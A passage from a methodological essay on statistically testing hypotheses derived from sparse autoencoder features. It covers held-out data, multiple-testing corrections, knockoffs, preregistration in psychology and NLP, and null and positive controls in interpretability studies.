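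Related texts also carry less information than the same number of independent texts, even when they are all on the same side of the split. Fafchamps and Labonne use a standard correction that divides the sample size by $1 + (c-1)\rho$, where $c$ is the number of texts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, 4,000 texts carry about as much information as 2,050 independent ones.

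In studies of language models, the confound that held-out data fails to catch is usually a shared prompt template. If the harmful prompts all begin "Write a guide to" and the harmless ones all begin "Can you explain", a feature that responds only to the opening words will still separate the two sets on held-out prompts, however many there are. Holding out whole templates exposes the problem, because an effect that depends on the template disappears on prompts with a new one. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755, but they also compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. Without this restriction, most of a typical probe's coefficient came from differences between groups of prompts that didn't match in these ways.

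Using one language model both to propose hypotheses and to judge them creates a different risk. The model may interpret a word such as "surprise" in the same unusual way when it writes the label and when it annotates the test texts, so the hypothesis passes with a meaning that no human reader would give it. Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o to write labels and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to annotate. HypoGeniC, one of the methods they compared theirs with, uses the same model for both by default. Two models from the same company may still share unusual interpretations, so a model from another developer, or a person annotating a few hundred texts, is a better check. If the effect is much smaller with the new annotations, the original model was probably marking something other than what a reader would take the label to mean.

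The last leak is looking at the test set more than once. An analyst who sees a hypothesis fail, rewords it and tries again is exploring the test set. If the hypothesis is false and ten rewordings behave like independent tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass at the 5% level. Results typically improve with each round on the test set, then fall sharply on newly collected data. Fafchamps and Labonne suggest giving the test half to a third party, who releases it only when the analysis is final.

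### When there is too little data to split

If a dataset has 600 survey answers, half of them may be too few to confirm anything. Statisticians have several ways to get more from a small sample, but none fits SAE hypotheses perfectly.

Cross-fitting divides the data into parts, explores on all but one, tests on the part left out and repeats until each part has been tested on. Every row contributes to a test, but the results can only be pooled if each round tests the same hypothesis. Jacob Carlson argues in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* that labels are unlikely to be stable enough across rounds for this at the sample sizes researchers usually have. One round might produce the label "mentions surprise" and the next "describes an unexpected outcome". Cross-fitting can still estimate how well the whole procedure performs on average.

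Data thinning divides each observation instead of the list, so every headline appears in both the exploration set and the test set. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) describes how to split a number into two independent parts that add up to it and follow the same kind of distribution. For example, if a headline got 60 clicks, a program can toss a coin for each click and send perhaps 31 to the exploration count and 29 to the test count. The two counts are independent if the clicks follow a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of separate events.

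*Data fission* (2021) describes a related method that splits each measurement in two. If a measurement follows a bell curve with a known spread, an analyst can draw random noise with the same spread, explore the measurement plus the noise, and test on the measurement minus the noise. The two versions are independent, and their average is the original measurement. For most other distributions, the two parts are not independent, which makes the test much more complicated. Ordinary sample splitting is a special case of the more general method in *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023).

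With text, thinning splits the clicks but not the headlines. If a result holds up on the second set of clicks, it was not an accident of who clicked that day, but it may still be an accident of which headlines were in the sample. To make a claim about headlines in general, the researcher needs to test it on other headlines.

Inference after selection tests a hypothesis on all the data and adjusts the p-value for how the hypothesis was chosen. Suppose an analyst reports a feature only if its result is more than 3 standard errors above zero, and one feature reaches 3.5. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.0002. But about 17% of unrelated features that exceed 3 also exceed 3.5, so the p-value given the selection is 0.17. A result of 4.5 would have an adjusted p-value of 0.0025. Neufeld and colleagues warn that this adjustment can remove almost all power in some settings. It also requires a selection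 rule that the analyst can write down.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, a way to look at a test set many times. The analyst has access to the test set only through a program called Thresholdout. The analyst can request an average, such as how often the headline that mentions surprise wins, and the program computes it on both the exploration set and the test set. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold (0.01, say, with some random noise added), the program returns the exploration figure, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the test figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

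The method works because the analyst can't tailor hypotheses to details of the test set that the program never reveals. In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that few of them draw on the budget. But to guarantee answers to 20 questions to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.1 million test texts, even with a budget of one. If the analyst fixes the 20 questions in advance, a standard bound requires only about 335. The method may work with far less data than the theorem requires, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a set of 600 survey answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that covers more kinds of hypothesis and is meant for confirming them before publication.

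Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that is useful after an accidental look at the test set. If the analyst has received $k$ yes-or-no answers from it, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, so they could have led to at most $2^k$ hypotheses. Dividing the significance level by $2^k$ corrects for all of them. After three such looks, the analyst would test the next hypothesis at 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The correction is manageable for a few looks, but after twenty the threshold would be about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is too strict to be practical.

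### Correcting for 20 tests

Even on a clean test set, 20 false hypotheses will produce one false positive on average at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025 here. The probability of any false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Movva and colleagues used this threshold for each set of 20 hypotheses.

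The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the hypotheses that pass. The analyst chooses a tolerable rate $q$, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last position $i$ at which the p-value is at most $iq/m$. Every hypothesis up to that position passes. Here are the nine smallest of 20 invented p-values, with $q = 0.05$; the other eleven are all above 0.05.

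| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | yes | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | yes | pass | pass |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0075 | yes | pass | pass |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.0100 | yes | pass | fail |
| 5 | 0.0130 | 0.0125 | no | pass | fail |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0150 | yes | pass | fail |
| 7 | 0.0290 | 0.0175 | no | fail | fail |
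| 8 | 0.0410 | 0.0200 | no | fail | fail |
| 9 | 0.0480 | 0.0225 | no | fail | fail |

Nine hypotheses would pass without a correction. Six pass under Benjamini–Hochberg and three under Bonferroni. The fifth passes under Benjamini–Hochberg even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the sixth has a larger p-value and is within its limit. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any relation between the tests, but it is much stricter, and only two of these hypotheses would pass under it.

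Bonferroni suits a researcher who will assert each claim on its own, for example by telling an editor to change how headlines are written. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list that will go on to further experiments, where one false lead among twenty wastes little effort. The choice can double a hit rate, as it does here, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing which correction was used.

### Testing every feature at once

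The same kind of correction can cover a whole SAE, and the researcher then needs no split to test the link between features and the outcome. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a method called knockoffs. For each feature, a program generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from the features and the copies together, and each feature gets the score

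$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the copy's. An unrelated feature should lose to its copy as often as it wins. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The method selects features with scores of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\max\{1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}\}} \le q$$

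Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With $q$ at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

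The guarantee depends on the copies being statistically interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features followed a joint normal distribution, and acknowledges this assumption in the abstract but writes in the body of the paper that the method doesn't assume normality. SAE features are mostly zero with occasional spikes, and one of the top ten fired on only 5% of the sentences. A normal distribution describes such features poorly, so the true error rate could be above 10%. Even if the assumption held, the 10% limit would apply only to the average over repetitions, so Enkhbayar's suggested wording, that at most 10% of the 129 are false, is too strong.

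The other 75% of the 512 features are not necessarily noise or spurious correlations, although Enkhbayar concludes that they are. A feature can also fail because the sample is too small or because another feature carries the same information. Keeping only the most active features also discarded over 32,000 others untested, probably including most of the rare ones. I would treat the 129 that passed as a good shortlist for labelling and testing on new reviews. Guo and colleagues add that controlling selection errors in this way does not test the effect of intervening on a feature.

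Carlson's framework is designed for small collections of text, such as survey answers, and tests thousands of features together. It uses an SAE that someone else has already trained, which must be independent of the data under study. A feature counts as present in a text if it fires on any token. The framework doesn't preselect features by their link to the outcome, so the multiple-testing correction covers the entire search.

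Carlson limits the probability of $k$ or more false positives, rather than the probability of even one. To find the cut-off for $k = 5$, a program calculates how far each text deviates from the average on every feature. It multiplies all of a text's deviations by the same random number, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, which preserves the correlations between features. It then adds up the results for each feature, records the fifth-largest total, and repeats the process many times with new random numbers. The cut-off is the value that the fifth-largest total exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions, and a feature counts as a discovery if its real statistic is above that cut-off.

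Carlson reanalyzed 673 answers from an experiment in which some people had read a news article about inflation and then explained its causes in their own words. Of 5,548 features, only 3 passed when the test limited the probability of any false positive, while 17 passed when it limited the probability of five or more ($k = 5$) to 5%. Carlson can therefore be fairly confident that at least 13 of the 17 are real.

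The framework can also limit the share of false discoveries, but this works well only for long lists. In another experiment, 162 features passed with $k = 5$. Four false ones would be 2.5% of these, so a researcher who accepts up to 10% could add the next 13 features. With 17 discoveries, four false ones would be 24%, and the rule for a 10% limit would return no discoveries.

These guarantees hold in the limit of large samples. The theorem requires $\log^5(pn)/n$ to approach zero as the number of texts $n$ and the number of features $p$ grow. For 673 texts and 5,548 features, this quantity is still above 1,000. The method may still work at this size, since the condition only concerns the limit, but the evidence for that has to come from simulations. In Carlson's simulations, which were based on real SAE data, the error rate stayed under control in all but the smallest samples. One of the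 reanalyses has only 138 texts, so I trust its error rate less.

The guarantee also applies only to features, not to their labels. Carlson sets aside 10 to 20% of the texts to score the labels, and calls a discovery well interpreted if a language model given the label predicts with more than 75% accuracy whether the feature fires on each of those texts. None of the 3 features that passed the stricter test in the inflation experiment met this threshold. But the threshold is too easy to meet for rare features. If a feature fires on 5% of texts, a label that applies to no text is 95% accurate. Carlson also defines versions of the score based on precision and recall, which would expose such a label, but does not report them for these experiments.

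### What counts as new data

All of these methods guard against mistaking a chance pattern in one sample for a real one. Whether a hypothesis holds elsewhere depends on what else, besides the sample, changes between the exploration and the test.

| What is new | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Texts from the same source | The label fits the feature, or the concept predicts the outcome, in that source |
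| A retrained SAE with another random seed | The method finds this concept reliably |
| Another language model | The claim about model behaviour extends beyond one model |
| Another population or period | The concept predicts the outcome for other readers, places or years |

Held-out Upworthy headlines are new texts from the same source, so they provide little evidence about readers of a financial newspaper. A researcher can partly test whether a hypothesis holds for a new population by holding out the latest year of data. If the hypothesis passes on a random split but fails on the latest year, it probably held in earlier years and no longer does.

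Retraining an SAE from a different random seed can produce a noticeably different set of features. If the surprise feature does not reappear, the SAE is a less dependable source of hypotheses than it seemed, but this does not weaken the claim about headlines. Reappearance matters more for a claim about the feature itself, such as that removing it changes what a model writes. An effect that appears with only one of five SAEs may be real for that one direction in the model's activations, but it is weak evidence that the model has a distinct component for the concept.

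Claims about language models in general have to be tested on other models, and the sample size is then the number of models. Guo and colleagues used four pairs of a model and an SAE. If a pattern had a 50% chance of appearing in each pair by coincidence, it would appear in all four independent pairs one time in 16, however many prompts the researchers ran on each. Models that share training data or an architecture are not fully independent, so four related models may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

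## Preregistering the follow-up tests

An analyst with a locked test set must still choose which hypotheses to test, what prompt to give the judge (the language model that marks which texts contain each concept), which texts to exclude, and what p-value counts as a pass. Anyone who makes these choices after seeing some test results can bias them towards success without noticing. To preregister a test, the analyst writes the choices down and deposits the dated file before seeing any test results.

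Suppose 40 hypotheses are all false. With one test each at the 5% level, about two will pass. If the analyst tries five judge prompts on each hypothesis and keeps the most favourable result, about nine will pass, assuming the five behave like independent tests. Results from real prompts are correlated, so the true figure would lie between two and nine. Testing on held-out data does not prevent this increase.

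Registration also keeps failed hypotheses in the count. A paper that reports 12 confirmed hypotheses has a hit rate of 80% if the team tested 15, 30% if it tested 40 and 6% if it tested 200. Without a dated list of the hypotheses the team planned to test, readers can't tell how many it tested.

### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have used preregistration long enough to study its effects. Some journals also offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is hard to believe, since tests with 80% power would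 support only 80% of hypotheses even if every one were true. But selective publication and flexible analysis may not explain the whole gap, because some researchers may have chosen registered reports for riskier ideas.

Preregistration without a promise to publish seems to do less. In *Preregistration in practice* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 others on related topics from the same years. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies but found neither. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power calculation.

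For the registered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted only hypotheses whose results they could find in the published paper. If a team registered ten hypotheses and reported only the six that were supported, the four missing ones would not have lowered its hit rate. A dated file is therefore of limited use unless the team reports the result for every hypothesis in it.

Research can go wrong even when the researchers advocate these methods. In one well-known example, four laboratories tested 16 new findings with large samples and preregistration. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) reported that 86% of replication attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% in earlier projects, and credited the rigorous methods.

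*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), lists four problems: the paper misstated what the project was designed to test, it said the main analyses were preregistered when they were not, the researchers chose outcome measures with knowledge of the data, and they reported data and analyses incompletely. According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the original plan was to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The data did not support that idea, and the published paper put most of that result in the supplement and reported replicability instead.

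It was also unclear what the 86% was a percentage of. Jessica, who reviewed the paper during the journal's investigation, found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant effects from the pilot studies and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory studies. An effect that has already passed a confirmatory test is much more likely to replicate than one from a pilot, so the 86% means little until we know which effects it describes. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories working without these methods. Critics could tell from the registered plan that the outcome had changed, so the retraction doesn't show that preregistration is useless, but someone has to compare the plan with the paper.

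### Proposals for language models

NLP researchers have been slow to adopt preregistration. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. They proposed questions for researchers to answer in advance about their hypotheses, variables, parameter settings and data splits, and how the analysis will test each hypothesis. For studies of a system's errors, they added questions about which errors the researchers expect, how they will sample outputs and how many judges will assess them. They also favoured registered reports, though they knew of no journal in the field that offered them.

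*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a more detailed template for experiments in which language models stand in for human participants. Researchers record the exact model version, every prompt word for word, the sampling settings, the limit on retries and how they will handle refusals. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions of an experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present their agreement as a robust finding.

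The template also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and which models they tried in pilot runs, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Readers need to know if researchers tried fifteen prompts, though Vaccaro does not regard doing so as misconduct.

Pilot runs can change a hit rate even if every later test is valid. Suppose an SAE produces 200 hypotheses, 40 of them true, and that 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones pass a test. If one team registers and tests 40 at random, it will confirm about 8, a hit rate of 20%. Another team first tests all 200 on spare data and registers the 40 or so that pass, about 32 true and 8 false. On fresh data, about 26 of those pass again, a hit rate of 65%. Both teams used the same SAE and reported their registered tests honestly, but the second team's hit rate also reflects its screening. Readers can interpret that rate only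 if the team discloses the 160 hypotheses it dropped.

### Objections to registration

Some economists think registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from trying one version after another. But low cost also makes cheating easy, since a researcher can run the test first and register it afterwards. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One imagines the physician Hippocrates examining his patients' injuries, seeing which of two ideas seems to hold, and registering only that one.

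Vaccaro's template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, which discourages lying but can't prevent it. Using test data that the researcher cannot see is safer. A colleague can hold the click counts, or the team can register its hypotheses now and test them on next month's headlines. For claims about a model, someone else can write the test prompts after the registration. Anything the researcher ran earlier then counts as a pilot. The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue objects that this allows only one registered study per dataset, while few papers introduce a new dataset. The other philosopher welcomes the pressure to create new test sets.

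A second worry is that registration encourages dull questions. The sceptic in the dialogue points to a study of a multilingual model, which found, among other things, that knowledge transferred best between structurally similar languages. The researchers could hardly have listed all their findings in advance. The defender of registration replies that such work is exploratory and doesn't need to be registered. But if registered work gains prestige, supervisors may steer students towards safe predictions, a bias the defender says would be welcome.

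*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as no less novel or creative, and as much more rigorous. This is reassuring, but the study covered only completed research, so it can't show which ideas people dropped because they were hard to register. A team using an SAE might also fill its list with obvious hypotheses to raise its hit rate. It can prevent this by choosing hypotheses with a fixed rule, such as taking the 40 features most strongly related to the outcome.

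Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, objects more fundamentally that when someone thought of a hypothesis has no bearing on the evidence for it. Suppose a researcher sees that people's mood improved after they ate an apple a day, then reasons that vitamin C improves mood and apples contain vitamin C. The reasoning uses only facts known before the study, so in Rubin's view the result supports the hypothesis just as well as if the researcher had predicted it. On this view, readers need a clear rationale, open data and code, and results from other reasonable analyses.

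SAE hypotheses usually lack a rationale independent of the exploration data. The main reason to suspect that a concept raises clicks is that its feature predicted clicks in that data. Rubin also distinguishes hypotheses drawn from the current results from those deduced from earlier knowledge. Testing on held-out data solves this problem, and I think Rubin is then largely right about any single hypothesis, provided the test data played no part in choosing the hypothesis or its test.

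Every failed hypothesis affects a hit rate, because the rate describes the whole list. Rubin argues that leaving out a failed hypothesis is harmless if it has no bearing on the conclusion, but a hit rate does not meet that condition. Publishing the data does not reveal the failures, because a file of headlines does not show which concepts someone looked for in them. A team could get much of the benefit of registration by publishing code that generates the full list of hypotheses from a fixed random seed, though readers would still not know how many versions of the code came before it.

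Finally, plans often run into problems when researchers try them on real models. A model may be withdrawn, refuse half the questions or answer in a format that the program can't read. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) had to replace a model that its provider had shut down, and the program could not read 25% of the replacement's answers. The team can find most such faults by first running the whole procedure on exploration data. Vaccaro also allows staged plans, in which researchers write down in advance what they will change if, say, accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%.

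When surprises remain, Søgaard and colleagues conclude, researchers must be free to reclassify a confirmatory study as exploratory. They compare two researchers who both expect one training method to beat its rivals. One finds that another method does better and publishes that result, while the other keeps trying datasets until the favoured method wins. Forbidding any departure from the plan could push people towards the second behaviour, which is worse. A preregistered study can still report the first researcher's finding, as long as the paper presents it as exploratory.

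### A registration for 40 hypotheses

This invented registration fits on about a page. A real one would give names, dates and file links.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many of 40 concepts suggested by an SAE predict which of two headlines gets more clicks? |
| Data | One pair of headlines from each of 20,000 articles on a news site that showed them to visitors at random. The team explored 10,000 pairs. A colleague outside the team holds the clicks for the other 10,000, and no one on the team has seen them. |
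| Hypotheses | The attached list of 40, each with a concept and a direction. They come from the 40 features with the largest Lasso coefficients in the exploration set. The team removed none by hand. |
| Pilot runs | Three SAE sizes, four labelling prompts and six judge prompts, all on exploration data. The team kept the judge prompt that agreed best with two human readers on 300 headlines. |
| Judge | The exact model version and settings, with the attached prompt. The judge sees one headline at a time and no clicks. |
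| Test | Take the test pairs in which exactly one headline contains the concept. Count how often the headline predicted to win has the higher click rate, and compare this with 50% in a one-sided binomial test. |
| Threshold | p < 0.00125, which is 0.05 divided by 40. |
| Exclusions | Pairs with equal click rates, or with fewer than 500 views for either headline. If the judge gives an unreadable answer twice, the program drops that pair for that hypothesis. |
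| Not testable | Fewer than 200 usable pairs, or more than 5% of pairs dropped because of unreadable answers. |
| Primary outcome | The number of hypotheses that pass, divided by 40. Those that are not testable stay in the 40. |
| Secondary outcomes | The same share with a judge from another developer, and with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%. |
| Deviations | The team logs each change with its date and reason. A change made before the colleague releases the clicks amends the plan. After that, the original test decides the primary outcome, and any other analysis appears beside it, marked "post hoc". |
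| Reporting | The team will publish the result for every hypothesis within three months of the release. |

A concept that separates 1,000 pairs passes if the predicted headline wins about 55% of them, but a concept that separates only 200 needs about 61%. Rare concepts therefore fail more easily, and some will not be testable. If 12 of 40 hypotheses pass and 10 are not testable, the registered hit rate is 30%, but a team that dropped those 10 afterwards could report 40%.

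The rule for deviations matters most when a change seems obviously right. Suppose the team receives the clicks, sees that the surprise hypothesis has failed, and notices that the judge marked "surprisingly cheap" as surprise. The team corrects the judge's prompt, and the hypothesis passes. The correction may well be an improvement, but the team looked for the fault because the hypothesis failed, and probably did not check the hypotheses that passed as closely. The hypothesis still counts as a failure in the primary outcome, and the corrected version needs to be tested on new data.

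The team can deposit the file on a public site such as the Open Science Framework. The team can keep the registration private until the study is finished, so no one can steal the ideas, as van Miltenburg and colleagues point out. A record that stays with the researchers is weaker. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means that the researchers kept dated local files with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper acknowledges that this is not a third-party registry. A hash proves the date only if someone outside the team received it at the time.

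### Papers that report what they predicted

Some recent interpretability papers already include such records. Chen studied a way of scoring labels in which a language model reads a label and some excerpts with marked words, then judges whether those words fit the label. The scoring program marks the excerpts differently depending on whether the feature fires, so a rule can score well by looking only at the marks. In the paper, Chen uses a dagger to identify every analysis chosen after seeing the data.

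One of those rules compares the number of marks in each excerpt with the largest number in the set. It scored 0.905, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing. Because Chen had found the rule after seeing other results, this was only a promising lead. Chen then fixed the rule, registered a test and ran it on 500 features not used before, where the rule scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. The paper also reports that the rule's advantage remained uncertain on a small set of runs from another model.

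Another test shows how a rule written in advance can settle an ambiguous result. Other researchers had reported a difference of 0.03 between the label scores of two SAEs, and Chen asked whether a rule that only counts marks would show a difference as large. Under the registration, the verdict would be "as large" if the difference was at least 0.03 in size and its interval excluded zero, "equal to within it" if the whole interval lay between −0.03 and 0.03, and "not resolved" otherwise. The difference was −0.028, with an interval from −0.041 to −0.015, so the paper reports "not resolved". Without the registration, one writer might have stressed that the interval excludes zero and another that the difference is smaller in size than 0.03.

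Registering a decision rule prevents an author from changing it after a disappointing result, but the rule can still miss real effects. Chen also tested whether the way the examples were cut changes which features get the best scores, and concluded that such harm was "not shown". In a check with artificially added cues, the same rule never reported harm in 200 draws at any of the levels tried. The cues had barely changed the ranking, however, so the check left open whether the rule would detect a real reordering.

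Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, had to replace the measure they had registered to test their theory of when an SAE represents a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, by a single direction for fruit. The registered measure scored the SAE one example at a time, but the number of members in each family dominated the scores. They developed a new measure on 50 families, froze it and tested it on new families. The new correlations were −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another, as the theory predicted. This is a reasonable way to recover from a bad measure, and the fresh test is evidence for the theory. But the theory had two chances to succeed, and the abstract mentions only the second. The result of the first is in the supplement.

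Full lists of predictions are more informative than single examples. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of how models change with extra training, lists 70 predictions from its original experiments. Fifty held, 17 failed at least in part, and the researchers could not interpret three. The success rate was 71%, or 75% without those three. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) likewise keeps "unscoreable" as an outcome separate from pass and failure. Its researchers also trained three models that they have not evaluated or inspected, and reserved them for registered predictions. These models are close to held-out data for claims about training, where each run counts as one observation.

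Failed predictions can also be useful. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, set numerical thresholds before the analysis. It credits three of its most useful results to failures that the thresholds made "sharp instead of negotiable". Not every analysis needs thresholds set in advance, and a few words are enough to label one as exploratory or post hoc. Guo and colleagues label their "Turkish" example post hoc in the caption, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how models represent data, presents its exploratory and post hoc analyses as descriptions of the results, not tests.

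### When registration is not worth the trouble

Analysts don't need to preregister an afternoon of browsing features, and a plan written before they know the tool would probably be wrong. They also don't need to preregister a test whose only purpose is to decide which feature to examine next. If a false lead wastes only ten minutes, a full registration takes more time than it saves.

Preregistration also adds little when the result is obvious and easy to repeat. If removing a feature makes a model stop answering in French on every prompt, anyone with the model can check this, and no choice of threshold would change the conclusion. Preregistration helps more when effects are small or variable, because the choice of prompt or exclusion rule can decide whether they pass the test.

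Preregistering a test doesn't make it confirmatory if the analyst has already searched the data. If there is only one training run or one small survey, calling the result exploratory is more honest than registering an analysis whose outcome is partly known.

A team that doesn't write a full registration can still email a colleague the list of hypotheses, the judge prompt, the exclusions and the threshold before running the test. This takes perhaps 15 minutes and is enough for many internal projects. A full registration is worth writing if the team intends to publish a hit rate or use it to choose between tools, because other people will rely on the hit rate's denominator.

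## Checking the tests on features known to be empty or real

Suppose a team runs a preregistered test on 100 SAE hypotheses and 30 pass. All 100 could be false if the test passes 30% of false hypotheses, or all 100 could be true if it detects only 30% of true ones. Even with a locked test set and a dated plan, the team can't distinguish these cases without running the same test on hypotheses it already knows to be true or false.

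Null controls are candidates known to carry no relevant information, and the share of them that pass a test estimates its false-pass rate. The test's detection rate can be estimated the same way from positive controls, which are candidates known to be real. Null controls are needed even when the significance level is set at 5%, because the test passes 5% of false hypotheses only if its assumptions hold. Texts that are related to each other can violate the assumption of independence and raise that rate.

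*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an October study of tests in physics and interpretability, has an extreme example of a test that an empty result can pass. When physicists reduce a complicated system to a few variables, they often check that those variables predict their own future. The researchers mapped every state of 129 chaotic systems to zero. This reduction passed the check for 124 of the systems, because a quantity that is always zero is easy to predict even though it describes nothing about the system. The other five failed because of numerical errors.

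### Building null controls

A good null control resembles a real candidate in everything except the property under test.

| Null control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction in activation space | The number of dimensions | Any relation to what the SAE learned |
| A feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled | The sizes of the coordinates | The direction itself |
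| Another feature that fires about as often and as strongly | The general disturbance from removing a feature | The link to the concept |
| SAE with frozen random parts | The design and the training data | Learned directions or learned firing patterns |
| SAE trained on an untrained model | The texts and the model's design | Everything the model learned |
| Shuffled outcomes | The texts and their annotations | The link between concept and outcome |

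Almost any test can reject a random direction, so rejecting one is weak evidence that the test works. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses a harder control. Li trained several SAEs on the same image model from different random seeds and tested whether removing a feature changes the model's output in the same way as removing its counterpart from another SAE. For the control, Li copied an SAE and kept every feature's direction but shuffled the encoder weights that determine when each feature fires, so each feature and its counterpart responded to different inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed. In a second copy, Li changed only the order and scaling of the features, which leaves their effects intact, and all 640 pairs passed.

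For headline hypotheses, the analyst can shuffle which headline won in each pair and rerun the final test. If several pairs come from the same article, the analyst should swap the winners in all of them or in none. Shuffling each pair separately would destroy the dependence between pairs, and that dependence is one reason the real test can be too lenient.

### Building positive controls

Positive controls are harder to find because researchers rarely know that a feature is real. One solution is to plant an effect. The registration for 40 headline hypotheses required each concept to reach p < 0.00125. Suppose people identify 1,000 pairs in which exactly one headline contains a certain concept, and a program then assigns the winners so that this headline wins with a chosen probability. With perfect annotation, the test would detect a 53% win rate about 12% of the time, a 55% win rate about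 54% of the time, and a 58% win rate about 98% of the time. A detection rate therefore can't be interpreted without the effect size, and it makes sense to plant the smallest effect that would matter to the editor. If the judge annotates the headlines instead, the detection rate also reflects its mistakes.

Another solution is to use an artificial model whose true features the researcher chose. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on such a model and counted an SAE feature as matching a true one if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, a common standard for recovery. (Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and directions at right angles have a cosine of 0.) In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 matched features never fired when the true feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE, this happened with 17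 of 22. Some of the features that never fired could still steer the model when Bal amplified them.

A researcher who picked positive controls by direction alone would therefore include some that no removal test could detect, and would underestimate the test's sensitivity. Bal also looked for 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven had a matching feature, and one of those was silent. Seven is too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

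### Enrichment and ablation on the same features

The October study defines three rates. The null acceptance rate is the share of null controls that pass a first, descriptive test. The positive acceptance rate is the share of real candidates that pass it. The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that also pass a second test, which checks a consequence of the claim.

For its SAE experiment, the team trained four SAEs, one on each of two layers in two small open language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It split 1,200 Wikipedia passages into three parts, using the first 60% to train the SAEs, the next 20% to assign each feature a concept, and the last 20% to test whether removing the feature affected that concept.

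Here a feature's concept is the single token whose frequency rises by the largest factor right after the feature fires. That factor is the token's enrichment. If "London" makes up 0.1% of all tokens but 5% of tokens right after the feature fires, its enrichment is 50. A feature passes the descriptive test if its token's enrichment is above 4. For each SAE, the team tried four null controls: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a feature with noise added to its direction, and a feature that hardly ever fires. All 16 controls failed the test, with enrichment of at most 1.2.

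This result is weaker than it looks. The noisy features were meant to be hard to reject, but the noise had reduced their enrichment from 137–187 to about 1, and the paper itself says the set of controls "tests little". In an earlier run with a different definition of the concept, one noisy feature passed with an enrichment of 69. Even if the 16 were a random sample of all empty features, zero passes would be consistent with a false-pass rate of up to about 17%.

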